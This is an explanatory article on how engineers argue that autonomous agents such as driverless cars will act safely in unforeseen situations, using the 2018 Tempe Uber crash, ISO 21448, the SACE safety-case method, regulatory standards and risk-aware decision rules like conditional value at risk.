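# How to show that an autonomous agent will act safely in situations its designers did not foresee

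## Why safe behaviour in tests does not settle how an agent acts in a new situation

An autonomous agent is a system that senses its surroundings and acts without a person choosing each action. Examples include driverless cars, warehouse robots, insulin pumps that set their own dose and software agents that carry out tasks on a computer. Engineers test such systems before release, often extensively, but tests cover only situations that someone set up or that happened to occur during testing. Anyone who vouches for an agent's safety must therefore infer how it will act in new situations from how it acted in those it has met. The fullest public record of how this inference can fail comes from driverless cars, and in particular from one fatal crash.

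### The Tempe crash

On the night of March 18, 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental automated driving system struck and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road where there was no crosswalk. The automated system was driving, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The radar first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 350 feet away and travelling at 44 mph.

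| Seconds before impact | Label the system gave her | Path it predicted for her |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Static |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and other | Alternately static and along the neighbouring lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the neighbouring lane |
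| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's lane |

The system never labelled her a pedestrian. Each time the label changed, the software discarded the object's past positions, so it could not detect her steady movement across the road. Instead, it predicted her path from the typical goal for her current label. A vehicle or bicycle in a lane would presumably continue along it, while an "other" object had no goal and was treated as stationary. The designers had not given pedestrians the goal of crossing away from a crosswalk. The software could still have predicted such a crossing from a pedestrian's measured speed and direction, but only if it kept the label "pedestrian" on the same object for long enough.

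The system registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² (about 0.7 g) or changing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. The system then suppressed braking for one second, without alerting the operator, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. By the end of that second, the permitted braking could not prevent the collision, and the design did not allow hard braking just to reduce the impact. The car sounded an alert and started a plan to slow down gradually, but it hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

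Each of these choices had a reason. Uber added the delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently when it didn't need to, and the NTSB accepted that a momentary delay "may be reasonable from a technical perspective" in a system under development. Uber also had Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking switch off during automated driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brake module could not rank commands from two sources. Discarding an old track makes some sense if a new label usually means a new object, and most traffic does follow its lane. The design worked as long as labels stayed steady, pedestrians kept to crosswalks and the operator watched the road. Volvo later simulated 20 variants of the woman's movement, assuming ideal sensors, and found that its own braking system would have avoided her in 17 and hit her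 at under 10 mph in the other three.

Uber's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. Between September 2016 and the crash, they had been in 37 other crashes and incidents in automated mode, and in 33 of those another vehicle had run into the test car. Nobody could have worked out from this record how the software would respond to a person wheeling a bicycle across the lanes, though an outsider might well have found the record reassuring.

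The situation in the Tempe crash was new to the software, but it was foreseeable. Uber's operators had occasionally encountered people crossing midblock, their training covered it, and the NTSB held that anyone testing in a city should anticipate it. The board named the operator's distraction by her phone as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and poor oversight of its operators among the contributing factors.

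### The basic terms

*Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022) describes an autonomous agent as a function that turns sensor inputs into actions, usually while keeping some internal state. This function is the agent's policy, whether engineers wrote it by hand or trained it on data.

Much of the safety vocabulary comes from ISO 21448 (International Organization for Standardization, 2022), a standard for road vehicles that can be dangerous even when every part works. It defines a hazard as a potential source of harm arising from the vehicle's hazardous behaviour. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. The older companion standard, ISO 26262, ties hazards to malfunctions, and *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) points out that this approach assumes a system will be safe if it carries out its design perfectly. The Tempe car reported no sensor or system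 failure on the night of the crash, and its software largely did what its makers had built it to do.

ISO describes such cases as a causal chain. A triggering condition activates a functional insufficiency, which is a gap in the system's specification or a limit on its technical ability, and hazardous behaviour follows. *Tailoring STPA for SOTIF* (Ahlbrecht et al., 2025) gives the example of a car that perceives lane edges poorly. Snow covers the kerb, and the car drives over it where people are standing at a bus stop beside the lane. Some insufficiencies cause harm only in combination with others, as seems to have happened in Tempe. The unstable labels would have mattered less if the software had kept its tracking history, and the one-second delay would have mattered less if it had made a correct prediction sooner. A hazardous scenario is a task, a state of the environment and a decision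 by the agent that together can lead to harm.

The operating domain is the set of conditions in which the designers meant the agent to act on its own. Car engineers call it the operational design domain. Uber's domain covered mapped routes at up to 45 mph, by day or night, in most weather short of heavy rain or snow. The crash happened well within that domain, on a dry road under street lights. Koopman and Widen add that someone or something must enforce the domain. A human pilot is supposed to avoid weather the aircraft cannot handle, but an agent with no pilot must itself decline to start outside its domain. It must also respond acceptably when an unforeseen event suddenly takes it outside.

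A novel situation is one that the designers did not anticipate, or that differs materially from those they used in design, training and testing. Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train or test the system and the data it receives in use. The two often occur together, but either can occur alone. A mattress falling off a lorry may be a novel situation even when traffic is otherwise unchanged. If the number of cyclists in a city doubles, the distribution has shifted, even if every cyclist resembles those in the training data.

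### Chance and ignorance

Some of the uncertainty an agent faces comes from randomness in the world. A radar pulse may bring back no echo, and the driver ahead may or may not brake. Even a designer with perfect statistics could not say which will happen next. Engineers call this aleatory uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in the designers' knowledge, which more data or more thought can reduce.

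Epistemic uncertainty itself comes in two forms, and a little notation keeps them apart. Suppose a designer draws up a list *S* of scenarios and estimates the risk of a policy as

*R* = Σ *p*(*s*) × *h*(*s*), summed over every scenario *s* in *S*,

where *p*(*s*) is how often the scenario occurs per hour of operation and *h*(*s*) is the average harm when the agent follows its policy in it. The designer may have a scenario on the list and only a poor idea of its *p*(*s*). That is ignorance of a probability. Or the scenario may be missing from *S* altogether, which is ignorance that a possibility exists. In that case the sum lacks a term, and since no term can be negative, the omission can only make the estimated risk too low.

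An unknown probability is often easy to estimate. After the crash, the city of Tempe counted people along 500 feet of N. Mill Avenue at the NTSB's request. It found 66 pedestrians and 12 cyclists in 24 hours, though a nearby musical event had probably raised the numbers. Anyone who had thought to ask how often pedestrians appeared there could have had a rough answer in a day.

Counts of that kind don't help with a possibility that nobody has considered. Rueß and Burton call this "ontological" uncertainty and trace it to open environments, which no one can specify completely and which contain conditions previously unknown or even unknowable. They add that the operating domain can drift over time, so a list of conditions that was adequate at release may later be incomplete. Many of the missing situations are probably combinations of familiar conditions, and twenty conditions that can each be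 present or absent yield more than a million combinations. At Uber, people crossing midblock, unstable labels and false alarms were all known problems, but nobody there seems to have worked out what they would do together.

In April 2024, engineers and researchers from the car industry, aviation and machine learning spent a week at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre, discussing how to build autonomous systems and assure their safety. They agreed that "unknown unknowns" will always be unavoidable for autonomous systems in the real world, and that missing knowledge can produce unjustified confidence in the evidence for safety (Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues, 2024, *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems*).

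### The four areas of ISO 21448

ISO 21448 explicitly allows for scenarios the designers don't know about. It sorts the scenarios relevant to a vehicle's use by whether the designers know of them and whether they cause hazardous behaviour. The numbering in the first column below comes from *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025).

| Area | Scenarios | What the designers try to do |
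|---|---|---|
| 1 | Known, not hazardous | Keep them safe and add to them |
| 2 | Known, hazardous | Evaluate the risk and change the system until it is acceptable |
| 3 | Unknown, hazardous | Find as many as possible and show that the remaining risk is low enough |
| 4 | Unknown, not hazardous | Little directly; exploration turns some of them into known safe ones |

*White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) identifies the explicit attention to unknown dangers as the original part of the standard. In practice, the work consists largely of moving scenarios between areas. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) is a worked safety case for a pedestrian braking system. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. The paper describes how an unknown hazardous scenario becomes a known hazardous one when validation reveals it. Engineers can then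 change the system so that the scenario no longer causes hazardous behaviour. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) offers a rough guide for learned components. It gives inputs from outside the training distribution as examples of the unknown unsafe, and inputs from outside the operating domain as examples of the known unsafe.

Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024) note in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* that the size of an area in the scheme represents the number of scenarios in it, not their risk. One common, deadly scenario can carry more risk than a thousand rare, trivial ones, so a team may remove many unknown hazards and still reduce the risk very little. Designers can evaluate known hazardous scenarios one at a time, but for unknown ones the standard, as Reichenbächer and colleagues summarise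 it, requires them to show by statistics-based testing that the risk is low enough.

The standard gives only loose guidance on how to do this. According to *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), it suggests 16 ways of evaluating the remaining risk but contains no method for determining the number and probability of the hazardous scenarios. A better-drafted standard would help only to a degree, because nobody can list the unknown scenarios; a scenario is no longer unknown once someone has identified it. Which scenarios are hazardous also depends on the system and its software version, so an update can make a previously safe scenario hazardous even if nothing in the street has changed.

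### What a demonstration has to rest on

Nobody can write a test for a situation that nobody has thought of. A self-driving car may encounter one by chance during road testing, but a rare situation is likely to appear only over an enormous distance. Test results show only how the agent behaved in those tests. Any conclusion about a different situation also needs a premise that holds both there and in the tests, and the results alone cannot establish that premise.

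The most natural assumption for extending test results to new situations is that an agent will act similarly in similar situations. Even this assumption needs evidence for learned systems, which Patel and colleagues note may behave inconsistently with similar inputs and unpredictably in new events.

Engineers have also based safety arguments on premises other than safe behaviour in tests. A mathematical proof covers every situation that satisfies its assumptions, including those nobody has imagined, but no others. Troubitsyna and colleagues record that the Dagstuhl participants regarded such proofs as dependent on context and the verification of decisions in unforeseen situations as an unsolved problem. A fallback action, such as pulling over, can be used in many situations that no designer listed, provided that it is safe in them. A novelty detector needs a good model of familiar situations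 rather than a list of unfamiliar ones, but it has to react in time. Statistical estimates include harm from unlisted scenarios, as long as future conditions resemble the sampled ones. Limiting the agent's use reduces the range of situations it can meet, if the limit holds.

Uber's test programme assumed that the operator would catch whatever the software missed, including a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond and prevent the crash. But research has consistently found that people are very poor at watching for failures in automation, and that they do worse as the automation becomes more reliable. While the car was moving that night, the operator spent 34 percent of the time looking down towards where she had put her phone. An inward-facing camera recorded this, but Uber's supervisors told investigators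 that they rarely reviewed such videos.

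## Stating the claim and dividing it into parts that evidence can support

A safety case should explicitly state assumptions like Uber's reliance on its operator, so that someone can check them. Its writers state one claim about the whole system and divide it into smaller claims until a test result, an analysis or a proof can support each one.

*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, by Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues at the University of York (2026), sets out a method for doing this for autonomous agents in general, from driverless cars to insulin pumps. It provides outlines of the argument and describes the work engineers must do to fill them in. The method covers only the period before deployment.

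### Inside and outside the operating domain

The top claim in SACE is that the agent is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life. Hawkins and colleagues divide this into two claims, that the agent is safe within its operating domain and that it remains safe outside it.

Claims about safety inside and outside the agent's intended domain need different kinds of evidence. Engineers can describe the domain, list the scenarios they expect in it and test the agent against them. They can do much less of this for conditions they have excluded, so they have to show that the agent recognises the domain's boundary and responds safely after crossing it. Some crossings are planned, as when a human driver takes over, and others happen by accident.

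If a safety case covered only conditions inside the domain, a manufacturer could make the case easier to write by shrinking the domain. A car approved only for dry roads would need no evidence about driving in rain, but it may well be on the road when a shower starts.

Novel situations can also arise inside the domain, however, as in the Tempe crash, which happened inside Uber's. Hawkins and colleagues accept that the list of scenarios for a city street will always be incomplete, so they want a separate argument for trusting the list. Experienced people with different backgrounds can review it, and engineers can compare it with records from agents already in operation to find events it leaves out.

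### From the domain to the agent's decisions

The description of the domain has to be detailed enough to show what could go wrong. For example, an office robot's lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, may not detect a translucent door, so the description should include what the doors are made of. For a shuttle bus in a pedestrian area, "people" is too broad, because children and adults differ in ways that affect safety. But each added distinction multiplies the combinations to analyze, and Hawkins and colleagues warn that too much detail makes the analysis unmanageable.

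The engineers then break each scenario into steps. At some steps the agent needs a fact about its surroundings, which the engineers write as a yes-or-no question, such as whether there is an obstacle in the robot's path. At other steps, called decision points, the agent has to choose what to do. For each decision point, the engineers list the available actions and combine every action with what is really there and what the agent believes is there.

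Hawkins and colleagues work through the example of a robot that follows a planned path through a building and may meet an object on the way.

| Object in the path? | Does the robot believe there is one? | Action | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Continue at the same speed | Collision |
| Yes | Yes | Continue more slowly | Less severe collision |
| Yes | Yes | Go round it | Safe |
| Yes | Yes | Stop and wait | Possible obstruction |
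| Yes | No | Continue at the same speed | Collision |
| Yes | No | Continue more slowly | Less severe collision |
| Yes | No | Go round it | Not possible |
| Yes | No | Stop and wait | Possible obstruction |
| No | No | Continue at the same speed | Safe |

Stopping can be hazardous whether or not the robot has detected the object. A robot standing in a corridor could block people trying to get out during a fire. This extract from the table has no row for a robot that detects an object where there is none. In another example from the guidance, a car at a roundabout wrongly detects a cyclist and stops, and the driver behind, who sees no reason to stop, may run into it. For an insulin pump, doing nothing means leaving the infusion rate unchanged, which can be dangerous if the patient's blood sugar is rising.

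A robot that drives into an object at full speed does the same damage whether or not it detected the object. SACE therefore leaves the agent's belief out of the hazardous scenario and treats it as a possible cause. Here the scenario is that the robot is following its path, a static object is in the way and the robot keeps its speed and direction. The belief still helps engineers decide what to repair, because they need to look at how the robot chooses actions if it detected the object and at its sensing if it did not. They can also add to the scenario conditions that affect how severe the harm is. The same collision might bruise an adult but break a small child's bones, and a wet floor would make the robot slower to brake.

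The table can cover some unforeseen situations because its descriptions are broad. "An object in the path" includes a fallen ceiling panel or a sleeping dog as well as the chairs and boxes that the engineers had in mind. But broad descriptions also hide differences, such as the one between a child and an adult. More detailed tables grow very quickly. One yes-or-no fact and four actions give 16 combinations, and three such facts give 256.

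The method would probably have identified the right hazardous scenario for Uber's car, in which a person moves into the car's path and the car keeps going. It would not have revealed that the car discarded tracking history, which helped cause the crash. SACE leaves such causes to a later stage, when engineers look for dangerous failures that their design choices have introduced.

After identifying the hazardous scenarios, engineers write rules that would make each one acceptably unlikely or harmless. Hawkins and colleagues call these rules the safe operating concept. They cover the whole agent's observable behavior, and its components are dealt with later. For instance, a car must keep far enough behind the vehicle in front to react if that vehicle brakes suddenly. To turn this into a distance, engineers have to make assumptions about both vehicles' brakes and the grip of the road, and the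 safety case must state and justify those assumptions. The concept may also narrow the domain under certain conditions. A shuttle that loses its long-range sensors might continue at low speed to a place where passengers can get out, since its short-range sensors are good enough for that.

### How safe is sufficiently safe?

Hawkins and colleagues expect someone else to define "sufficiently safe", and they explain why this is difficult. People may tolerate less risk from a machine than from a person doing the same job, new risks have to be weighed against the harm that automation prevents, and there are ethical questions. Whatever definition the engineers receive becomes the acceptance criterion, the level of risk that the safety case must show the system does not exceed.

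The car industry's established definition of safety is the absence of unreasonable risk, as *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) notes. This definition allows for changing views about which risks are tolerable, but it sets no numerical limit, so two careful assessors could agree on all the evidence and still disagree about whether the remaining risk is reasonable.

Another approach is to compare the agent with a human driver, which requires choosing a kind of driver. The Law Commissions of England and Wales and of Scotland, which advise on law reform, consulted on three options: a competent and careful driver, a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, and the average driver. None won a majority. When a later government consultation proposed the competent and careful driver, 56 percent of respondents were in favour and 39 percent against, according to the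 UK Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026), a consultation on the country's safety principles for self-driving vehicles.

The choice matters because the average includes people who drive drunk, tired or distracted. A fleet of automated cars could reduce deaths by replacing those drivers and still drive worse than a careful person would. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires safety principles that aim both for vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent drivers and for roads that are safer with the vehicles than without them.

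Members of the public in workshops for the Department for Transport found "careful and competent" somewhat ambiguous. They tended to explain it by describing behaviour and seldom mentioned statistics. That makes the standard fairly easy to apply after an accident, when investigators can ask what a careful driver would have done, but harder to apply beforehand, when nobody knows what situation the car will be in.

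The third option is a fixed numerical rate, as in civil aviation, where regulators expect catastrophic failures of an airliner's systems to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. A fixed rate gives everyone the same target, but somebody still has to justify it, and a single total can hide an unfair distribution of harm. For example, deaths could fall overall while more cyclists died. Hawkins and colleagues mention a proposal to judge driverless cars scenario by scenario instead, partly to share the risk more fairly. But assessors can only judge the scenarios they have listed. A rate per kilometre includes harm from every situation the car encounters, foreseen or not, so it seems the better criterion for novel situations, provided someone can estimate it.

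### What regulators accept as proof

On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum on vehicle rules voted for the first global regulations on fully automated driving. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) reported that manufacturers would have to provide evidence that a system poses "no unreasonable risk". According to the Department for Transport, the system must also be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver".

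The manufacturer must run a safety management system, an organised way of finding and controlling risks within the company, which includes monitoring the cars once they are on the road. It must also submit a safety case made up of claims, arguments and evidence. Assessors examine how it tested the cars in simulation, on tracks and on public roads. Japan's co-chair of the drafting group told the forum in March that the rules rely more on these elements than on strict test methods with pass marks, according to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation.

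Manufacturers also have some freedom to interpret the human comparison. The proposed *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would have them explain how they determine what a competent and careful driver is, without presuming that any one approach is better. Two companies could therefore meet the same standard with quite different arguments, and much depends on whether the official reading them can tell a good argument from a poor one.

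Regulators are to audit the manufacturer's scenario analysis to check that it covers "reasonably foreseeable conditions", according to *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), on the law-firm blog Inside Global Tech. Those conditions would include a person crossing midblock, as in Tempe, but not obviously a situation that no reasonable person would have foreseen. The rules deal with such situations mainly after release, when the manufacturer must monitor its vehicles and report significant safety events to the authorities.

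The forum adopted the rules under two international agreements with different legal effects. Under the 1958 agreement, whose members include the EU countries and Japan, the regulation binds the countries that apply it, and each recognises the others' approvals. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, still describes this version as a draft. The draft will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties object within six months, by the end of January 2027. Under the 1998 agreement, which includes the United States and China, the text is a template that each country may turn into national law.

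China has approved a mandatory standard, effective 1 July 2027, that requires a self-driving system to be as safe as a "qualified and attentive" human driver (China Daily, *Safety rules for self-driving cars unveiled*, 2026).

UL 4600, a voluntary American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, also centres on the safety case. Philip Koopman, who co-wrote *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, was its principal author. The standard provides long lists of topics that a safety case should address, including hazards that engineers have overlooked before. These lists make it harder to forget a known problem, but they contain only problems that somebody has already thought of. The standard also calls for an independent assessment, but it sets no pass mark for safety and prescribes no particular road test.

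### Adding up the risk from novel situations

The risk sum in the previous section had no terms for scenarios missing from the list, and engineers cannot supply them one at a time. They can, however, add a single term for all novel situations together and divide it according to what the agent does. If the agent has a novelty detector and a fallback action, the expected harm per million kilometres is

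*R* = *n* × [*m* × *u* + (1 − *m*) × *f*] + *a* × *c*

where *n* is the number of novel situations per million kilometres and *m* is the share that the detector misses. The probability of harm is *u* in a missed situation and *f* in a detected one, where the agent uses its fallback. The last term covers false alarms: *a* is how many occur per million kilometres, and *c* is the probability that one of them causes harm, for example because the car brakes for no reason.

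These invented numbers illustrate how the parts combine. A novel situation arises once every 10,000 km. The detector misses 10 percent of these situations, and 5 percent of the missed ones cause harm. When the detector catches one, the fallback causes harm 0.5 percent of the time. False alarms occur once every 1,000 km, and 0.01 percent of them cause harm.

| Case | Number per million km | Probability of harm | Harms per million km |
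|---|---|---|---|
| Novel situation, missed | 10 | 5% | 0.50 |
| Novel situation, detected | 90 | 0.5% | 0.45 |
| False alarm | 1,000 | 0.01% | 0.10 |
| Total | | | 1.05 |

Nearly half of the harm comes from situations that the detector caught. Even a perfect detector would only reduce the total to 0.6, because the fallback would still go wrong in some of the 100 novel situations and the false alarms would continue. If engineers made the detector more sensitive, halving the share of missed situations to 5 percent but making false alarms ten times as frequent, the total would rise to about 1.7. With these numbers, the more sensitive detector would reduce the total only if false alarms stayed rarer than about one every 300 km.

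The share of novel situations that the detector misses is the hardest factor to know. Each alarm is recorded, so people can later check whether it was false and how the fallback turned out. A missed situation usually goes unnoticed unless it ends in a crash or someone finds it in the stored data. Engineers can test the detector on situations they kept out of its training, but they chose those situations themselves, and the ones that arise on the road may be harder to detect.

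Suppose the company's records show 90 correctly detected novel situations per million kilometres. If the detector misses 10 percent, there were 100 novel situations in total and the total risk is 1.05. If it misses half, there were 180, the car drove through 90 of them unaware, and the risk is 5.05. The alarm records would be the same in both cases. Crashes would eventually reveal the difference, but if missed situations cause half a crash per million kilometres, a small test fleet could drive for a long time before the first one.

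The sum is still useful, because it turns a vague claim into one that engineers can try to support. If the acceptance criterion allows two harms per million kilometres from novel situations, and the other figures are right, the agent meets it as long as the detector misses no more than about 24 percent. The safety case then needs evidence that the detector stays within that limit and that the other figures are right.

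### The danger of looking only for support

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, objected to this way of working in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). She warned that people whose job is to argue that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is and explain away evidence that it isn't, a tendency called confirmation bias. Engineers already try to build safe systems and to convince themselves that they have succeeded, so she thought a safety specialist contributes most by trying to show that the system is unsafe.

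In September 2006 a British Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case should have revealed the danger. The people who prepared it had widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Uber's 50,000 trips along its test route could have encouraged the same assumption.

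SACE partly answers the objection, since its decision tables start from the ways an agent could do harm. The argument that engineers later build on the tables is more prone to the bias. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that a qualified person from outside the team review the hazardous scenarios and the reasoning behind them, or that engineers do further analysis to look for mistakes. *Assessing a Safety Case* (2026) proposes a method for judging how well the evidence supports each claim, which would at least make it harder for a reviewer to approve the whole document on a general impression.

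Independent review can fail too. Haddon-Cave criticised the Nimrod project's independent adviser for endorsing the safety case without checking the work properly. A reviewer needs enough time and expertise to find problems, and should lose nothing by reporting them. Reviewers who work for a public authority may be freer to report problems than those the manufacturer pays, but they may know less about the system.

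A team can also make the search for counter-evidence part of the safety case. Beside each claim, the team lists the reasons it might be false, which safety engineers call defeaters, and then looks for evidence of each. For example, the claim that the detector misses no more than 24 percent of novel situations might be false because the detector's designers came up with all the test situations, or because the engineers ran every test in summer. Outsiders could address the first doubt by staging situations without telling the designers what to expect, and the team could address the second by testing again in winter. Any doubt that nobody has found a way to test should stay in the safety case, where whoever decides whether to release the agent can see it.

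## Choosing a rule for the safest action when outcomes are uncertain

The decision tables in the SACE guidance show what each action would lead to in each state of the world. In operation, an agent can rarely determine with certainty which state the world is in. At best it has a probability for each state, and an action that is safe in the most likely one may be disastrous in another. Engineers therefore have to give the agent a decision rule for choosing the safest action when outcomes are uncertain. The rule belongs in the safety case because two sensible rules can lead the same agent, with the same information, to take different actions.

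### Four decision rules

Let *h*(*a*, *s*) be the harm that follows when the agent takes action *a* in state *s*, and let *p*(*s*) be the probability of that state.

The most common rule in robotics is least expected harm. The agent picks the action with the smallest value of

*E*(*a*) = Σ *p*(*s*) × *h*(*a*, *s*), summed over every state *s*.

Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, doubt that safe behaviour on average is enough when lives are at stake. They ask whether a passenger would be happy to hear that, on average, her car does not crash.

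Least worst-case harm lies at the other extreme. The agent considers only the worst state for each action and picks the action with the smallest value of

*W*(*a*) = max *h*(*a*, *s*), taken over every state *s* that the designers count as possible.

Under this rule, designers use probabilities only to decide which states to count. The rule can be very restrictive. Majumdar and Pavone write that a car whose goal is never to crash "would never leave the garage".

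A cap on the probability of serious harm, which engineers call a chance constraint, permits an action only if

P[*h*(*a*, *s*) ≥ *L*] ≤ *ε*,

where *L* is the level of harm that counts as serious and *ε* is the highest acceptable probability. The cap separates permitted actions from forbidden ones without ranking them, so the agent needs a second rule, often one about speed or comfort, to choose among the actions that pass.

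Conditional value at risk, a measure from finance, is the average harm in the worst cases. Its definition starts from the value at risk *V*ₜ(*a*), which is the smallest level of harm that the action exceeds with a probability of no more than *t*. The agent picks the action with the smallest value of

*C*(*a*) = (1/*α*) × ∫ *V*ₜ(*a*) d*t*, integrated from *t* = 0 to *t* = *α*.

When the list of states is short, an engineer can do the calculation without calculus by sorting the outcomes from worst to best, taking them in order until their probabilities add up to *α*, and averaging the harm over that share. The result is the expected harm when *α* is 100 percent, and becomes the worst-case harm as *α* shrinks towards zero.

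### An object in the road

Suppose a car detects an object ahead that it cannot identify. The object is probably debris, but it may be a person, and another vehicle may be close behind. The probabilities and harms below are invented, and the harms are on a scale where hitting a person at full speed counts as 100.

| Action | Debris, road behind clear (90%) | Debris, vehicle close behind (8%) | Person (2%) |
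|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Slow and steer away | 0.5 | 2 | 20 |
| Emergency stop | 0.2 | 15 | 1 |

The four rules need these figures:

| Action | Expected harm | Probability of harm of 10 or more | Worst-case harm | Average harm in the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 2.00 | 2% | 100 | 40 |
| Slow and steer away | 1.01 | 2% | 20 | 9.2 |
| Emergency stop | 1.40 | 8% | 15 | 15 |

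Slowing and steering away has the least expected harm, even though continuing would be best if the object were debris and stopping would be best if it were a person.

Under the worst-case rule, the car makes an emergency stop because the worst outcome of that action is 15, compared with 20 and 100 for the others. It would do the same if the chance that the object was a person were one in a million, and a car that braked that hard for every plastic bag would probably cause many rear-end collisions.

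A 5 percent cap on the chance of harm of 10 or more forbids the stop, since there is an 8 percent chance of a vehicle close behind. The cap permits the car to continue towards what may be a person, and the car will do so if the second rule is to lose as little time as possible. The cap fails here because it treats a harm of 15 and a harm of 100 alike. Lowering it to 1 percent does not help, because that would forbid all three actions.

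Majumdar and Pavone give a more extreme example of the same fault. One action leads to a loss of 1, 2 or 3, with probabilities of 40, 40 and 20 percent. Another leads to a loss of 1, 1.99 or ten billion, with the same probabilities. At the 30 percent level, the value at risk is 2 for the first action and 1.99 for the second, so a robot that minimises value at risk will choose the second, despite its 20 percent chance of losing ten billion. They consider chance constraints suitable for yes-or-no events such as a collision, but not where the severity of the outcome varies widely. Out of a similar concern, the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, replaced value at risk with conditional value at risk in its 2014 guidelines for market risk.

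In the example, the car would slow if the designers compared actions by their average harm over the worst 5 percent of outcomes. For slowing, those outcomes are the 2 percent chance of a person, with a harm of 20, and 3 percentage points of the 8 percent chance of a vehicle behind, with a harm of 2. But if the designers averaged over less than about the worst 2.8 percent, the car would stop instead.

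The expected-harm rule is sensitive in a different way, because a small change in probability can change its choice. If the probability of a person rises from 2 to 5 percent, and the probability of debris with a clear road falls to 87 percent, stopping has an expected harm of 1.42 and slowing has 1.60, so the rule switches from slowing to stopping. With the chance of a vehicle behind fixed at 8 percent, continuing is best while the probability of a person is below about 0.8 percent, slowing is best from there to about 4.1 percent, and stopping is best above that. The rule therefore cannot reliably choose between slowing and stopping if the perception system cannot distinguish a 2 percent probability from a 5 percent one, and the system's estimate may well be even less precise for an object unlike any in its training data.

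The choice also depends on the harm scores. If a rear-end collision counted as 10 instead of 15, stopping would have slightly lower expected harm than slowing (1.00 versus 1.01), even at the original probabilities. These scores weigh injuries to people in cars against injuries to someone on foot, and the safety case has to justify them as openly as it justifies the probabilities.

When the acceptance criterion is a rate of harm per kilometre, a good argument for minimising expected harm is that expected harms add up over a journey, so reducing each one reduces the total. This assumes that the estimated probabilities are roughly right, which is more likely for rain on a familiar motorway than for a novel situation.

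### What makes a rule consistent

Engineers sometimes try to make an agent cautious by having it minimise the average cost plus the variance. Majumdar and Pavone show that this rule can select the worse of two controllers. In their example, one controller has a cost of 1, 2, 3 or 4, each with equal probability, and another has a cost of 2, 2, 3 or 4 in the same four cases. The first is never worse and sometimes better. But because its costs are more spread out, its average plus variance is 3.75, against 3.44 for the second, so a robot using this rule would choose the second.

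They propose six conditions to exclude such mistakes, and explain them by imagining an agency that makes a robot's owner deposit enough money to cover its risks. One condition is that if a robot costs at least as much as another in every case, it must need at least as large a deposit. Average plus variance breaks this condition. Another is that two robots together must not need a larger deposit than the sum of their separate ones, which value at risk can break. Expected cost, worst-case cost and conditional value at risk meet all six, so the conditions exclude some bad rules but leave the designers to decide how cautious to be.

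Recent planners for mobile robots use conditional value at risk in much this way. The planner in *RCSP* (2026) simulates each possible velocity against many sampled futures. It scores each velocity by the robot's average progress towards its goal minus a weighted average of the risk in the worst of those futures. This lowers the score of a move that looks fine on average but ends in a near miss in a few samples. *Distribution-Free Risk-Aware Planning and Control Under Uncertainty Using Conformal Spectral Risk Control* (2026) uses spectral risk measures, a wider family that includes conditional value at risk.

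Conditional value at risk can also give contradictory results when an agent makes many decisions in a row. Majumdar and Pavone describe a plan whose risk by this measure is unacceptable at the start but acceptable in every state that the first step could lead to. Applying the measure one step at a time removes the contradiction, but the resulting number is harder to interpret.

### When the probabilities are in doubt

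Conditional value at risk also gives some protection against wrong probabilities. The average harm over the worst 5 percent of outcomes equals the highest expected harm that can result when each state's probability may be raised to at most 20 times its original estimate. In the example, multiplying the 2 percent probability of a person by 20 gives 40 percent, so continuing has an expected harm of 40, the figure in the table. The measure offers no protection against a state that the designers left out, because that state's probability is zero and remains zero when multiplied by 20.

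An agent can instead keep several theories about the world and weight them by the evidence. Suppose the 2 percent chance of a person comes from two theories about objects on this stretch of road. One has 90 percent of the weight and puts the chance at 1 percent. The other has 10 percent of the weight and puts the chance at 11 percent. If the agent averages them, it gets 2 percent and slows. If it guards against the less likely theory being true, it stops, because at 11 percent the expected harm is about 1.5 from stopping and about 2.8 from slowing.

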